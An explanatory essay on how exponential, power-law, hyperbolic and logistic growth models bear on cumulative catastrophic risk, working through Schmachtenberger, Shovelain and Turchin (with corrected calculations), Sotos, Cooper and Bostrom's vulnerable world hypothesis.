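# Exponential and power-law models of technological progress and what they imply for cumulative risk

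## Growth laws, finite limits and cumulative risk

Growth laws are formulas for how a quantity increases over time. Forecasters fit them to records of technological progress, such as the price of solar panels or the number of components on a computer chip, and then extend the curve beyond the data. The best-known example is Moore's law. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review by Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), recounts how Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the component count of leading chips had doubled about every year since 1959. He expected similar progress for another decade or longer. Growth by a constant percentage per unit of time is exponential, and its doubling time stays the same. Power-law growth in time, where a quantity rises in proportion to time raised to a fixed exponent, also has no upper limit, but each doubling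 takes longer than the last.

The choice of curve matters to people who study catastrophic risk, because some of them infer from exponential progress that civilization cannot last. Their argument is short:

1. Technological capability grows exponentially.
2. The systems that have to bear its effects (an ecosystem, a state, the Earth as a whole) are finite.
3. So technology will eventually overwhelm them.

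In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, Daniel Schmachtenberger, who works on the future of civilization, reasons that people, firms and states compete at one another's expense, and that rivals quickly copy and improve any new tool that gives somebody an edge. He concludes that power therefore keeps growing exponentially. Some of that power damages the whole, and exponentially growing damage must eventually exceed what a finite world can take. He compares humanity to lions that suddenly become a thousand times faster, leaving gazelles no time to evolve, and that eat all the gazelles and then die out.

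The argument needs one more premise, that the load on a finite system keeps rising as capability rises. The examples below treat the two as proportional to keep the arithmetic simple. If the load instead grows as the square or square root of capability, exponential growth in capability still produces exponential growth in load, though at a different rate, and power-law growth over time still produces power-law growth. The premise fails if the load stops responding to capability beyond some point, or if people use the new capability to reduce the load.

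"Overwhelmed" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a load crosses a fixed limit, as when the weight on a bridge exceeds what the girders can hold. *Strengthening the Argument for Intrinsic AI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the word in this sense. It describes a typical existential risk as a process, such as a pandemic or a chain reaction, that grows exponentially until it has engulfed the Earth. But the word can also mean that small chances of catastrophe add up. A world with nuclear weapons may face the same modest risk of catastrophe every year and still be unlikely to get through a thousand years without one. With a fixed limit, catastrophe is certain once the limit is crossed and impossible before then, whereas with accumulating chances it could come tomorrow or not for a very long time. The two meanings need different mathematics, and the fixed limit is easier to start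 with.

### One equation for three growth laws

Economists often describe the growth of technology with a single equation:

dA/dt = c·A^φ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it rises per year, and c sets the pace. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing technology helps produce more of it. When A doubles, the yearly gain rises by 41 percent if φ is 0.5, doubles if φ is 1 and quadruples if φ is 2. If φ is 0, past progress makes no difference and A grows along a straight line. If φ is negative, each advance makes the next one harder. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) covers these cases for AI systems that help build their successors, but the equation is not specific to AI.

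Solving it takes one step. Divide both sides by A^φ and add up from the start, where A = 1. For every φ except 1 the result is

A^(1−φ) = 1 + (1−φ)·c·t

and for φ = 1 it is ln A = c·t, where ln is the natural logarithm. What happens next depends on whether 1 − φ is positive, zero or negative. Let c be 0.02 a year, so that technology starts out growing at 2 percent a year in every case.

**When φ is below 1, A follows a power law in time.** Here A = (1 + (1−φ)·c·t)^(1/(1−φ)), and for φ = 0.5 this becomes A = (1 + 0.01t)². The percentage growth rate falls towards zero, but A has no ceiling. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) stress this in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, because economists tend to treat anything slower than exponential growth as stagnation. Their formula is the same solution in different notation, and it covers everything between exponential growth and no growth.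 Even when φ is negative and the yearly gains shrink, A still grows without limit. In the φ = 0.5 example, A rises a millionfold when 1 + 0.01t reaches 1,000, which takes 99,900 years.

**When φ equals 1, growth is exponential.** The formula is A = e^(0.02t), where e is about 2.718. The doubling time is constant at about 35 years, and a millionfold rise takes about 691 years.

**When φ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic.** Because 1 − φ is negative, the right-hand side of the solution shrinks over time, and A becomes infinite when it reaches zero. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014), which applies the equation to counts of US patents, gives the date as 1/((φ−1)·c) when A starts at 1. For φ = 2 and c = 0.02, the curve is A = 1/(1 − 0.02t) and the singularity falls at the end of year 50.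 A reaches a million times its starting value about 26 minutes earlier.

The three cases differ most plainly in their doubling times. Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. At φ = 0.5, the first doubling takes 41 years, the second 59 and the third 83. At φ = 2, the first takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, and the times keep halving, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

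These enormous differences are barely visible at first. The three curves stand at 1.21, 1.22 and 1.25 after ten years, and at 1.56, 1.65 and 2 after 25. By year 49 the hyperbolic curve has reached 50, while the other two are still below 3. Anyone with only a decade of noisy data would struggle to tell which law was at work, though economists' estimates of φ come from much longer records. The growth law also depends on what is measured. A technology that grows exponentially when measured in transistors grows linearly when measured in doublings of transistors. A claim that "technology grows exponentially" therefore can't be checked unless it specifies a unit, and the relevant unit for the argument about finite systems is the load.

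A hyperbolic curve can describe much of a quantity's growth better than the alternatives, even though it predicts that the quantity will eventually become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in his field expects this to happen. The model stops matching reality before that point, just as exponential models do when a resource runs short. For a system with a fixed limit, the curve only has to be accurate until the load reaches that limit.

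Growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity, but the equation leaves out such cases. Its only faster-than-exponential paths are hyperbolic, and these all reach a singularity in finite time. Ord gives a counterexample from outside the equation. If dA/dt equals A·log(A), then A grows as a double exponential (an exponential whose exponent is itself an exponential), which eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date.

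### Three things that go by the name "power law"

So far "power law" has meant a power of time, but much of the literature on technology uses the term for a relation between cost and cumulative production that does not include time. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by the same fraction each time the total number built doubled. The general formula is cost = a·X^(−b), where X is cumulative production and a and b are constants. If b is 0.32, each doubling of X cuts the cost by about 20 percent. Tsai and colleagues list "experience curve", "learning curve", "power law" and "Wright's law" as names for this formula.

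A cost that follows a power law in cumulative production can also fall exponentially over time. Suppose a product's unit cost is proportional to X^−b, where X is a factory's cumulative output and b is positive. If X grows by a constant percentage a year, the cost falls by a constant percentage a year, a pattern forecasters call the generalized Moore's law. If the factory makes the same number of units every year, X grows linearly and the cost falls as a power of time. A power law for solar panels therefore doesn't imply that their progress is slower than exponential, because the rate of progress depends on how production grows. Which description fits the data better is a separate question.

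The same caution applies to the scaling laws of machine learning, under which a neural network's error falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of parameters or the computing power used in training. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, treats these laws as a form of Wright's curve in which experience is measured in text instead of aircraft built. They are power laws in experience, so error depends on time only through how fast developers add experience. Novikov also shows that "exponential" has a second use, which is almost the opposite of exponential growth. The exponential learning curve of psychology has the form 1 − e^(−γt), where γ is the rate of learning. The remaining error shrinks by a constant percentage per unit of time, so performance rises quickly and then flattens out under a ceiling.

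The remaining usage belongs to hyperbolic growth. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, start from the same equation, with 1+δ in place of φ, and write the solution as

p(t) ∝ (t_c − t)^(−1/δ)

where p is population, t_c is the date of the singularity and ∝ means "is proportional to". This is a power of the time left before the singularity. The example with φ = 2 has the same shape, since 1/(1 − 0.02t) equals 50/(50 − t). Johansen and Sornette call this "power law growth" and contrast it with exponential growth because it is faster. In the terms of the equation above, a power law in time has φ below 1 and a power law in time remaining has φ above 1. Two authors could both announce that technology follows a power law rather than an exponential and hold opposite views of where it is heading.

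Johansen and Sornette call an infinite population "clearly impossible on a finite Earth" and read the singularity as the sign of a coming change of regime. They too reason from the Earth's finiteness, but they conclude that the growth law must stop holding, whereas the argument about overwhelmed systems is that the system fails because growth continues to follow the law.

### A fixed limit and an unbounded load

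Suppose a system can bear a load of up to L, and the load grows with A. Ord derives the time that A needs to reach any given height. Every small gain dA takes a time equal to dA divided by the speed of growth at that point, and one adds these times up along the way. As long as the speed depends on A alone, varies smoothly and stays above zero at every level from the start up to L, the total is finite, and the load reaches L on some definite date. The sum involves nothing peculiar to exponentials. With the starting values used above, the years to the crossing are:

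| Limit, as a multiple of the starting load | φ = 0.5 (power law in time) | φ = 1 (exponential) | φ = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 216 | 115 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 3,062 | 345 | 49.95 |
| 1 million | 99,900 | 691 | 26 minutes short of 50 |
| 1 billion | 3.16 million | 1,036 | under 2 seconds short of 50 |

Every entry is finite. Linear growth would also cross these limits, as would growth with φ = −1, although a millionfold rise would take 25 trillion years in the latter case. For a fixed limit, the argument depends less on growth being exponential than it seems to, because any growth without a ceiling eventually crosses the limit and the growth law determines only when.

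The date of the crossing may be what matters. Suppose engineers make the system a thousand times sturdier, raising its limit from a million to a billion. This delays the crossing by about three million years under the power law in time, 345 years under the exponential, and 26 minutes under the hyperbolic law. This analysis assumes that the limit moves at most once. If the limit itself kept growing, whether and when the crossing happened would also depend on how fast the limit grew.

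What escapes the conclusion is growth with a ceiling. The standard example is the logistic curve, or S-curve, for which the equation gains a braking term:

dA/dt = c·A·(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket approaches zero, and so does growth. If K is 1,000 and c is 0.02, technology at level 10 is still growing at 1.98 percent a year, and few observers would notice the difference from 2 percent. In year 345, when the pure exponential reaches 1,000, the logistic curve is at about 500, and it keeps rising toward 1,000 without ever reaching it.

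Growth can continue forever without exceeding a fixed bound, but the argument requires unbounded growth. A ceiling on the load protects a finite system only if it is below what the system can bear. A logistic curve that levels off at 1,000 crosses a limit of 100 in year 235, only five years after the exponential does.

### Small chances that add up

These crossings are all deterministic, but being "overwhelmed" in the other sense is a matter of chance, so researchers study it with methods from the statistics of lifetimes.

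The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A civilization survives a century only if it survives every day of it, so its chance of surviving the century is the product of its daily chances of survival. If the hazard on a given day is δ (a small number), the chance of surviving that day is 1 − δ, which is very nearly e^(−δ). Multiplying these terms adds their exponents, so the chance of surviving the century is about e^(−X), where X is the sum of the daily hazards.

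*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) applies these definitions to existential catastrophes, meaning those that kill everyone or permanently reduce welfare to about zero. It calls X, taken over all future time, the cumulative risk. X can be larger than 1, so it is not a probability. When X is small, it nearly equals the chance of catastrophe, but the gap widens as X grows. An X of 0.1 means a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe, an X of 1 means 63 percent, and an X of 3 means 95 percent. The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if X is finite.

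The simplest case is a hazard that never changes. In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) consider n groups with access to a dangerous technology, each with the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a year. The chance that none of them does so in T years is (1 − p)^(nT). With one group and p = 0.1, the chance of surviving 28 years is 0.9^28, or about 5 percent. In the other notation, an annual chance of 10 percent corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.105 a year, so X after 28 years is 2.95 and e^(−2.95) gives the same 5 percent. Their draft also considers 100 groups, each with a one in 100,000 chance per year. The hazard is then roughly a hundred times lower, and the chance of catastrophe takes about 3,000 years to reach 95 percent, though it passes 10 percent after about a century.

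A lower constant hazard delays the outcome, much as a higher fixed limit does, but does not change it. X grows by the same amount every year without end, so the chance of surviving forever is zero even if technology does not grow at all.

X stays finite only if the hazard falls fast enough. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and shrinks exponentially at 2 percent a year, the total future hazard is 0.5 and the chance of surviving forever is 61 percent. If it starts at the same 1 percent but equals 1/(100 + t) in year t, it also falls towards zero, but its sum has no upper bound. The chance of survival is then 50 percent after a century and about 9 percent after a millennium, and it keeps falling towards zero. A hazard of 100/(100 + t)² falls fast enough to add up to exactly 1, which leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving forever. The difference between exponentials and power laws therefore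 also matters for how a hazard declines.

These sums do not include the level of technology, A. Including it requires an assumption about how the hazard depends on technology, which a growth law alone does not provide. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a hazard that depends on the level A, one that depends on the speed of technological development, dA/dt, and one that also depends on policy, which they measure by how much consumption people give up to make the world safer.

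## The view that exponential progress makes catastrophe nearly certain

With a constant hazard, catastrophe is certain only in the very long run. Some people expect it within decades because they think the hazard grows as technology gives more people more destructive power. Schmachtenberger reaches this conclusion by reasoning about how rivals behave, while Justin Shovelain and Alexey Turchin use a small probabilistic model.

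### Rivalry multiplied by technology

Schmachtenberger writes in Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* that "Rivalrous (win-lose) games multiplied by exponential technology self terminate." These games are the competition at others' expense described earlier, and players can cause harm without intending to, as when a trawler crew that only wants fish uses a mile-long net. In an interview with the podcast Future Thinkers, he lists disinformation as a harm alongside war and pollution, since anyone with an advantage gains by misleading competitors.

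Schmachtenberger counts as technology every method people consciously work out, including language and ways of organising a group. He calls it exponential because technology makes better technology, which in turn makes still better technology. But such feedback produces exponential growth only if φ in the growth equation is exactly 1, and weaker feedback gives a power law in time. He offers no measurement that would show which of the two occurs.

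"Multiplied by" means that motives stay the same while power grows. People have fought wars and ruined their soils for thousands of years, and he regards the newest weapons as much stronger versions of the catapult. "Self terminate" means that the game destroys what its players depend on. He thinks this happened locally to many earlier civilizations, including the Maya and Rome. Today one web of supply chains connects everybody, so in his view everything would collapse together.

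Jim Rutt gave Schmachtenberger the obvious reply, regulation, on The Jim Rutt Show. Governments could tax carbon at $50 a ton, rising to $200 over 15 years, and charge a matching tariff on goods from countries that refuse to join. Schmachtenberger answered that countries are themselves caught in what he calls a multipolar trap, where whoever holds back from a harmful but profitable act loses to whoever doesn't. Brazil or Russia could keep buying the untaxed goods, and voters in the taxed countries would then press for repeal. Within a country, firms hurt by a law have more money to spend on changing it than its supporters have to defend it. No government can enforce a law against someone who can retaliate with a nuclear weapon or an engineered pandemic.

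He considers it formally impossible for regulation to solve the problem, but he supports this with a list of ways regulation fails, not a proof. Cooperation has also succeeded in some cases. No terrorist has ever obtained a nuclear device, which the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, attributes mainly to cooperation between many nations, some of them rivals. In the 1970s, biologists halted their own research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its dangers. These cases show that rivalry can sometimes be contained for decades, but not that cooperation will hold against every future technology.

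He proposes removing the rivalry, since he believes nobody can get rid of the technology. He wants "anti-rivalrous" systems, in which no one can gain by harming the whole, much as the heart gains nothing by starving the lungs. His closest human example is the small tribe, where everyone sees what everyone else does and people rarely gain by cheating. A larger society would need the same transparency, and would have to notice and care for people who are becoming dangerous. He knows of no way to do this while private property exists. He also wants production to run in closed loops that neither use up resources nor accumulate waste. Rutt found the plan appealing but very sketchy, which seems fair.

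A simpler way to stop dangerous people is to watch everybody. The Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* describes Schmachtenberger's search for an alternative to the two futures he considers most likely, chaotic breakdown and the oppressive control that people build to prevent it.

### A growing number of dangerous agents

One part of this argument, that ever more people acquire the means to cause a catastrophe, can be quantified. Shovelain and Turchin start from an earlier model by Sotos, which has a fixed number of agents n, each with a fixed yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe. They consider it too static, because a civilization that stops inventing eventually runs out of resources. So they let the number of agents grow exponentially, as n(t) = a·e^(kt), where a is the starting number and k the growth rate.

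They reason that as equipment gets cheaper, more people can afford it, and that the distribution of wealth magnifies the effect. They estimate that halving a price in the United States roughly triples the number of possible buyers. So if the price falls exponentially, the number of agents grows exponentially, and at a faster rate.

The hazard at any moment is p times n(t). Adding it up from the start to year T gives

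X = (p·a/k)·(e^(kT) − 1)

and the chance of catastrophe by then is 1 − e^(−X). Shovelain and Turchin set a to 1, p to 0.00001 and k to 0.5. In their table the chance rises from about 1 percent in year 10 to 99 percent in year 20. They label year 10 as 2020, purely for illustration, and conclude that the risk is concentrated in a "dangerous decade" that could begin in the 2020s.

They calculated their table by putting n(t) into the formula for constant n instead of using the formula above. The draft still contains a note with the question of why one can't do this and has to multiply the survival chances of the separate years. The shortcut gives the wrong answer. In year 20 there are about 22,000 agents, and the shortcut counts all of them as if they had been active for 20 years, which makes 440,000 agent-years. Most of them arrived only recently, so the true total is about 44,000 agent-years.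 X is therefore a tenth as large, and the chance of catastrophe is 36 percent.

The growth rate also contains a smaller error. The number of agents is supposed to double every two years, but e^(0.5t) doubles every 1.39 years. The table below shows the chance of catastrophe with the first error corrected, and then with both corrected.

| Year (illustrative date) | Shovelain and Turchin | Hazards added up correctly | Also doubling every two years |
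|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2020) | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 12 (2022) | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 14 (2024) | 14% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 16 (2026) | 37% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 18 (2028) | 76% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 20 (2030) | 98.7% | 36% | 3% |
| 25 (2035) | not given | 99.5% | 15% |
| 35 (2045) | not given | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

The corrections change when the risk rises but not the shape of the curve. The chance of catastrophe still climbs from 5 to 95 percent in about eight years, or twelve if the number of agents doubles every two years. Either way, the climb takes just under six doublings, so the idea of a dangerous decade still holds.

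The model is also insensitive to p, which nobody knows. Shovelain and Turchin noticed that a tenfold change in p shifts the whole curve by only about five years. If p is ten times smaller, X is ten times smaller at every date, but the number of agents grows tenfold in 3.3 doublings, which take 4.6 years at k = 0.5. Even a millionfold error in p would move the date by less than 28 years. I think this is the best thing about the model, since it gives a strong conclusion from very little knowledge.

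Exponential growth greatly affects how fast the probability of catastrophe rises, although Shovelain and Turchin say it would still rise very quickly if some of the exponential terms were linear. Suppose that 100 new agents gain access every year, with the same p. The chance of catastrophe reaches 5 percent after ten years but 95 percent only after 77. Under this linear growth, which is a power law in time with an exponent of 1, catastrophe is still certain eventually, but the rise from 5 to 95 percent takes 67 years instead of about a decade.

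They then let p grow too, because each agent's technology becomes more capable. They assume that p rises as an exponential of an exponential, which takes the chance of catastrophe from 2 percent in year 2 to nearly 100 percent before year 3. This version is hard to take seriously because the formula gives p a value of 2.3 by year 3, and a probability cannot exceed 1. They ask in the draft whether p needs a cap. If p instead grew exponentially, its growth rate would add to that of n, so if both doubled every two years, the hazard would double every year.

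They also want to include new kinds of risk, but leave that formula unfinished. If the risks are independent, their hazards add, so ten equally dangerous technologies have the same effect as a tenfold rise in p and bring the date forward by about five years.

Shovelain and Turchin compare their result to Gompertz's law of ageing, under which the death rate rises exponentially with age. The two formulas are identical when p is constant. They explain the similarity by saying that an ageing body faces a growing number of possible diseases, each more dangerous as the body's defences weaken. The comparison makes it easy to picture decades of low risk followed by a fairly short period in which survival becomes very unlikely. But it adds little evidence, because actuaries can check Gompertz's law against millions of deaths and nobody has a sample of civilizations. The comparison is also imperfect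 because a society can strengthen its defences as it gets older.

On this view, a global catastrophe is nearly certain unless a smaller one stops technological progress before the global one becomes possible. By one estimate, smaller catastrophes are two to three times as likely as global ones. If that ratio holds at every moment, the probability that a smaller one comes first is two thirds to three quarters. But people who already have dangerous technology would keep it after progress stopped, so some hazard would remain. And if the number of agents grows fast enough, many smaller catastrophes could strike at once and add up to a global one.

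Otherwise, they think the way to avoid catastrophe is a global control system that licenses a limited number of agents. A superintelligent AI, a stronger United Nations or one dominant country would run it. Schmachtenberger would see this as the oppressive future he hopes to avoid.

### How well the assumptions hold

Prices are falling in some fields. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on AI benchmarks drops by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls the resulting spread of capabilities the "access effect". The same efficiency gains also help the biggest investors reach new capabilities before everyone else, which could give defenders a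 head start.

But causing a global catastrophe takes more than cheap access to an AI model, and the number of agents able to do it may not grow smoothly. In testimony to the US Congress, Esvelt (2021) put the number of actors with access to credible pandemic-class weapons at zero, as far as anyone knew, and expected thousands in the near future. A year later he estimated that perhaps 30,000 people had the relevant skills and lacked only the knowledge of a suitable virus, so n would jump as soon as somebody published that knowledge. With 30,000 agents and Shovelain and Turchin's p, the chance of catastrophe would reach 95 percent in ten years without any further growth. Esvelt calls the outcome he fears neither inevitable nor especially likely, which suggests that he would choose a much smaller p or expects countermeasures to work.

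Treating all agents as equally dangerous is a bigger problem. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of steps that an actor must complete, with a few powerful actors and very many weak ones. They find that the likely perpetrator is one of the powerful few, but that weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators when the chain gets shorter. So thousands of new agents may add almost nothing to the hazard for years and then add a lot. Montague (2023) thinks that only a large research programme could produce such a weapon, and that intelligence services could detect the programme. If so, the number of people with laboratory skills would matter much less.

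The historical record fits more than one reading. Bioterrorism has been very rare and small in scale. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes this mostly to technological limits and holds that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. If so, p is low today because people lack the means, and it will rise as those means spread. But Shovelain and Turchin's own example of computer viruses suggests that widespread attacks need not lead to catastrophe. They report that new malware rose from about one piece a year to a million a day by the 2010s, yet computing kept expanding.

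The agents also have to be independent. Suppose there is an even chance that no available technology could cause a global catastrophe. Then there is at least a 50 percent chance that every agent fails, so the probability of catastrophe cannot exceed 50 percent, however many agents there are. The model rules this out by treating p as a known number above zero.

The model also leaves out growth in defence. At k = 0.5, safeguards would have to cut p by 39 percent a year to hold the hazard steady, and if they cut it faster, X would stay finite. The model sets no limit on the number of agents either. If that number levelled off at 1,000, the hazard would settle at 1 percent a year and catastrophe would take centuries to become nearly certain.

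### The 2020s so far

By late 2026, neither a global catastrophe of the kind in the model nor the exception had happened. Covid-19 killed more people than any nuclear device has, as Esvelt points out, but it didn't stop technological progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the AI company Anthropic was quadrupling its spending on computing power every year.

Survival until 2026 is only weak evidence against the model. The published table gave a 63 percent chance of getting this far, and the corrected sum gives 94 percent. Someone who began with even odds between the published table and a world without any such risk should now give the table a 39 percent chance of being right. The same calculation gives 48 percent for the corrected version. If the catastrophe is human extinction, survival is arguably even weaker evidence, because nobody would be around to observe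 the alternative.

Shovelain and Turchin stopped work on the draft in 2018. When Turchin later posted it online, he wrote that he now considered AI and warfare with billions of drones more serious than the other risks. Its central idea, that accumulated risk grows faster than exponentially, still seemed right to him. Survival to 2035 would be much stronger evidence against the corrected calendar than survival to 2026 was. Even then, a defender of the model could explain survival by making p ten times smaller, which would delay the predicted catastrophe by another five years.

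## The view that any lasting hazard is enough, whatever the growth law

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (John Sotos, 2019) presents the model that Shovelain and Turchin found too static. Sotos writes that few people have been able to end civilization until now, but that biotechnology and similar technologies may give that power to thousands or millions. The model has no growth in it, but it still implies that a civilization probably doesn't last long once this has happened, even if the number of such people never rises again.

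The underlying reasoning is older. Martin Hellman, an inventor of public-key cryptography, applied it to nuclear weapons during the Cold War. *Nuclear War* describes someone who plays Russian roulette once a day. With 600 chambers instead of six, the player can expect to live a hundred times as long and has only a 5 percent chance of dying in the first month, but still dies eventually. Hellman thought that every false alarm, small war and stray missile likewise carried a small chance of starting a nuclear war, and that a century of such events made one "virtually inevitable". Halving the world's 50,000 warheads would not have changed his conclusion.

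### Many people with a small chance each

Sotos replaces the gun with people. Let E be the number of entities able to end civilization, and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that civilization survives y years is then the one Shovelain and Turchin give for a fixed number of groups, in different letters:

(1 − P)^(E·y)

Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the median lifetime, which is about 0.7/(E·P) when P is small. The mean lifetime is just under 1/(E·P). Only the product of E and P matters, so a thousand people with a one-in-a-million chance each are as dangerous as one person with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

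To estimate E, Sotos used PubMed, an index of the biomedical literature, to count the people who had written five or more papers on genetic techniques, and found about 180,000. P depends on psychology and society, and there is no index for it. Even with values he considers optimistic, Sotos gets a median lifetime of decades to centuries.

With 180,000 entities, a median of 100 years requires a P of about 1 in 26 million a year. The whole group would then produce one civilization-ending act every 144 years on average. A median of 10,000 years, which is longer than recorded history, would require a P of about 1 in 2.6 billion. Most people would find it hard to say which value of P is more realistic, even though the resulting medians differ by a factor of 100.

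The mathematician Joshua Cooper had proposed a similar model six years earlier, with a mean lifetime of 8,000 years, or an E·P of 1 in 8,000 a year if the hazard is constant. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper 2013) argues that any species able to build rockets will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone.

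Cooper and Sotos both wanted to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations despite the universe's many planets. The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever stops lifeless planets from producing visible civilizations the "Great Filter". A constant hazard makes a very effective filter, since half of all civilizations are gone after one median lifetime and three quarters after two. Sotos calculates that only one in 10^24 is left after 80 medians. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, cites an estimate of roughly 7 × 10^20 Earth-like planets around small, dim stars, plus 2 × 10^19 around stars like the Sun. If each had produced a civilization with a median lifetime of 100 years, fewer than one on average would last 7,000 years.

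Astronomers' failure to detect other civilizations is weak support for all this, however, because they would also detect none if civilizations hardly ever arose.

### Inventions that nobody can take back

Sotos needs a value for P, which nobody has. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes a related case that doesn't require one. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, so if the urn contains a black one and research continues, somebody will eventually draw it.

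Bostrom illustrates this with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. No government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city.

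The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will sooner or later give people powers that almost guarantee a civilizational disaster, unless the world has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something nearly everyone condemns, there is no dependable way to solve global coordination problems when national security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Most people pursue money, power or comfort, but a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and would probably have used them.

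This view does not depend on a particular growth law. As with a fixed limit, any growth that reaches the dangerous level is enough, and the law affects only when that happens.

Bostrom argues that how easy a technology must be to use before it threatens civilization depends on how much damage one use does. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If the same five people need a year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization to be destroyed within a few years. Sotos's E covers only the group with the pathogen, because destroying one city does not destroy civilization.

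Bostrom also describes dangers that don't depend on unusual people. In "safe first strike", whichever nuclear power attacks first survives almost unharmed, so ordinary leaders have a reason to attack. E might be only two, but P would be high. In "worse global warming", many people each do something profitable but slightly harmful, and the harm adds up. No single act is catastrophic, so the danger is more like a load approaching a fixed limit than a hazard rate.

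He insists that the hypothesis does not mean civilization is doomed. People could in principle restrict technology, change the distribution of motives, police far more effectively, or govern the world as a whole. He sees limited promise in restricting technology or changing motives, and most of his proposals concern policing and global governance. Inventing a defence can also remove a vulnerability.

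These qualifications make the hypothesis hard to test. Survival so far shows only that nobody has drawn a black ball yet, or that existing institutions were strong enough for the grey ones. Bostrom attributes this record to luck, but he also partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that it is false. His claim is more modest than Sotos's. His threshold for "devastation" is also lower, at the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

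### What growth adds to a constant hazard

Sotos holds E constant. Letting it grow shows how much the choice of growth law matters to his result.

Suppose the median lifetime would be 600 years if E stayed the same. The hazard rate is then 0.693/600, or about 1 in 866 a year. Now let E grow at first by 1 percent a year, with P unchanged. As a multiple of its starting value, E in year t is

- 1 + 0.01t if growth is linear,
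- (1 + 0.005t)² if it is quadratic,
- e^(0.01t) if it is exponential.

Linear and quadratic growth are power laws in time, with exponents of 1 and 2. The median is the year T in which the cumulative risk X reaches 0.693. That would take 600 years if E stayed at its starting level, so when E grows, T is the year in which E's yearly multiples of that level, summed from year 0, reach 600.

For linear growth the sum is T + 0.005T². Setting it equal to 600 and solving the quadratic equation gives T = 261 years.

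For quadratic growth the sum is [(1 + 0.005T)³ − 1]/0.015. This equals 600 when (1 + 0.005T)³ = 10, which gives T = 231 years.

For exponential growth, the sum is [e^(0.01T) − 1]/0.01. This equals 600 when e^(0.01T) = 7, so T = 100 ln 7, or about 195 years.

Any of these kinds of growth therefore cuts the median by more than half, while going from linear to exponential growth shortens it by only another 66 years. The growth laws differ more for civilizations that outlive the median. The chance of catastrophe reaches 5 percent after 37 years under all three laws, but it reaches 95 percent after 627 years with linear growth, 483 with quadratic and 329 with exponential. With a constant E, reaching 95 percent would take 2,593 years.

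Hyperbolic growth is the exception. If E follows 1/(1 − 0.01t), which also starts out growing at 1 percent a year, the median comes about three months before the singularity in year 100, and no civilization survives past that date. The formula can't hold all the way to the singularity, because E would have to become infinite, but by the median E has risen only about 400-fold.

Since P is so uncertain, it is worth repeating the calculation with other values. The table gives the median lifetime in years.

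| Growth of E | P ten times larger | Starting case | P ten times smaller | P a hundred times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 600 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Linear | 48 | 261 | 1,000 | 3,366 |
| Quadratic | 48 | 231 | 700 | 1,732 |
| Exponential | 47 | 195 | 411 | 640 |

Under exponential growth, a tenfold error in P moves the date by a roughly fixed number of years, as in Shovelain and Turchin's model. Their shift was only about five years because their number of agents grew much faster. At 1 percent a year, E takes 230 years to grow tenfold. The shifts in the table are already close to that, at 216 years (from 195 to 411) and 229 years (from 411 to 640).

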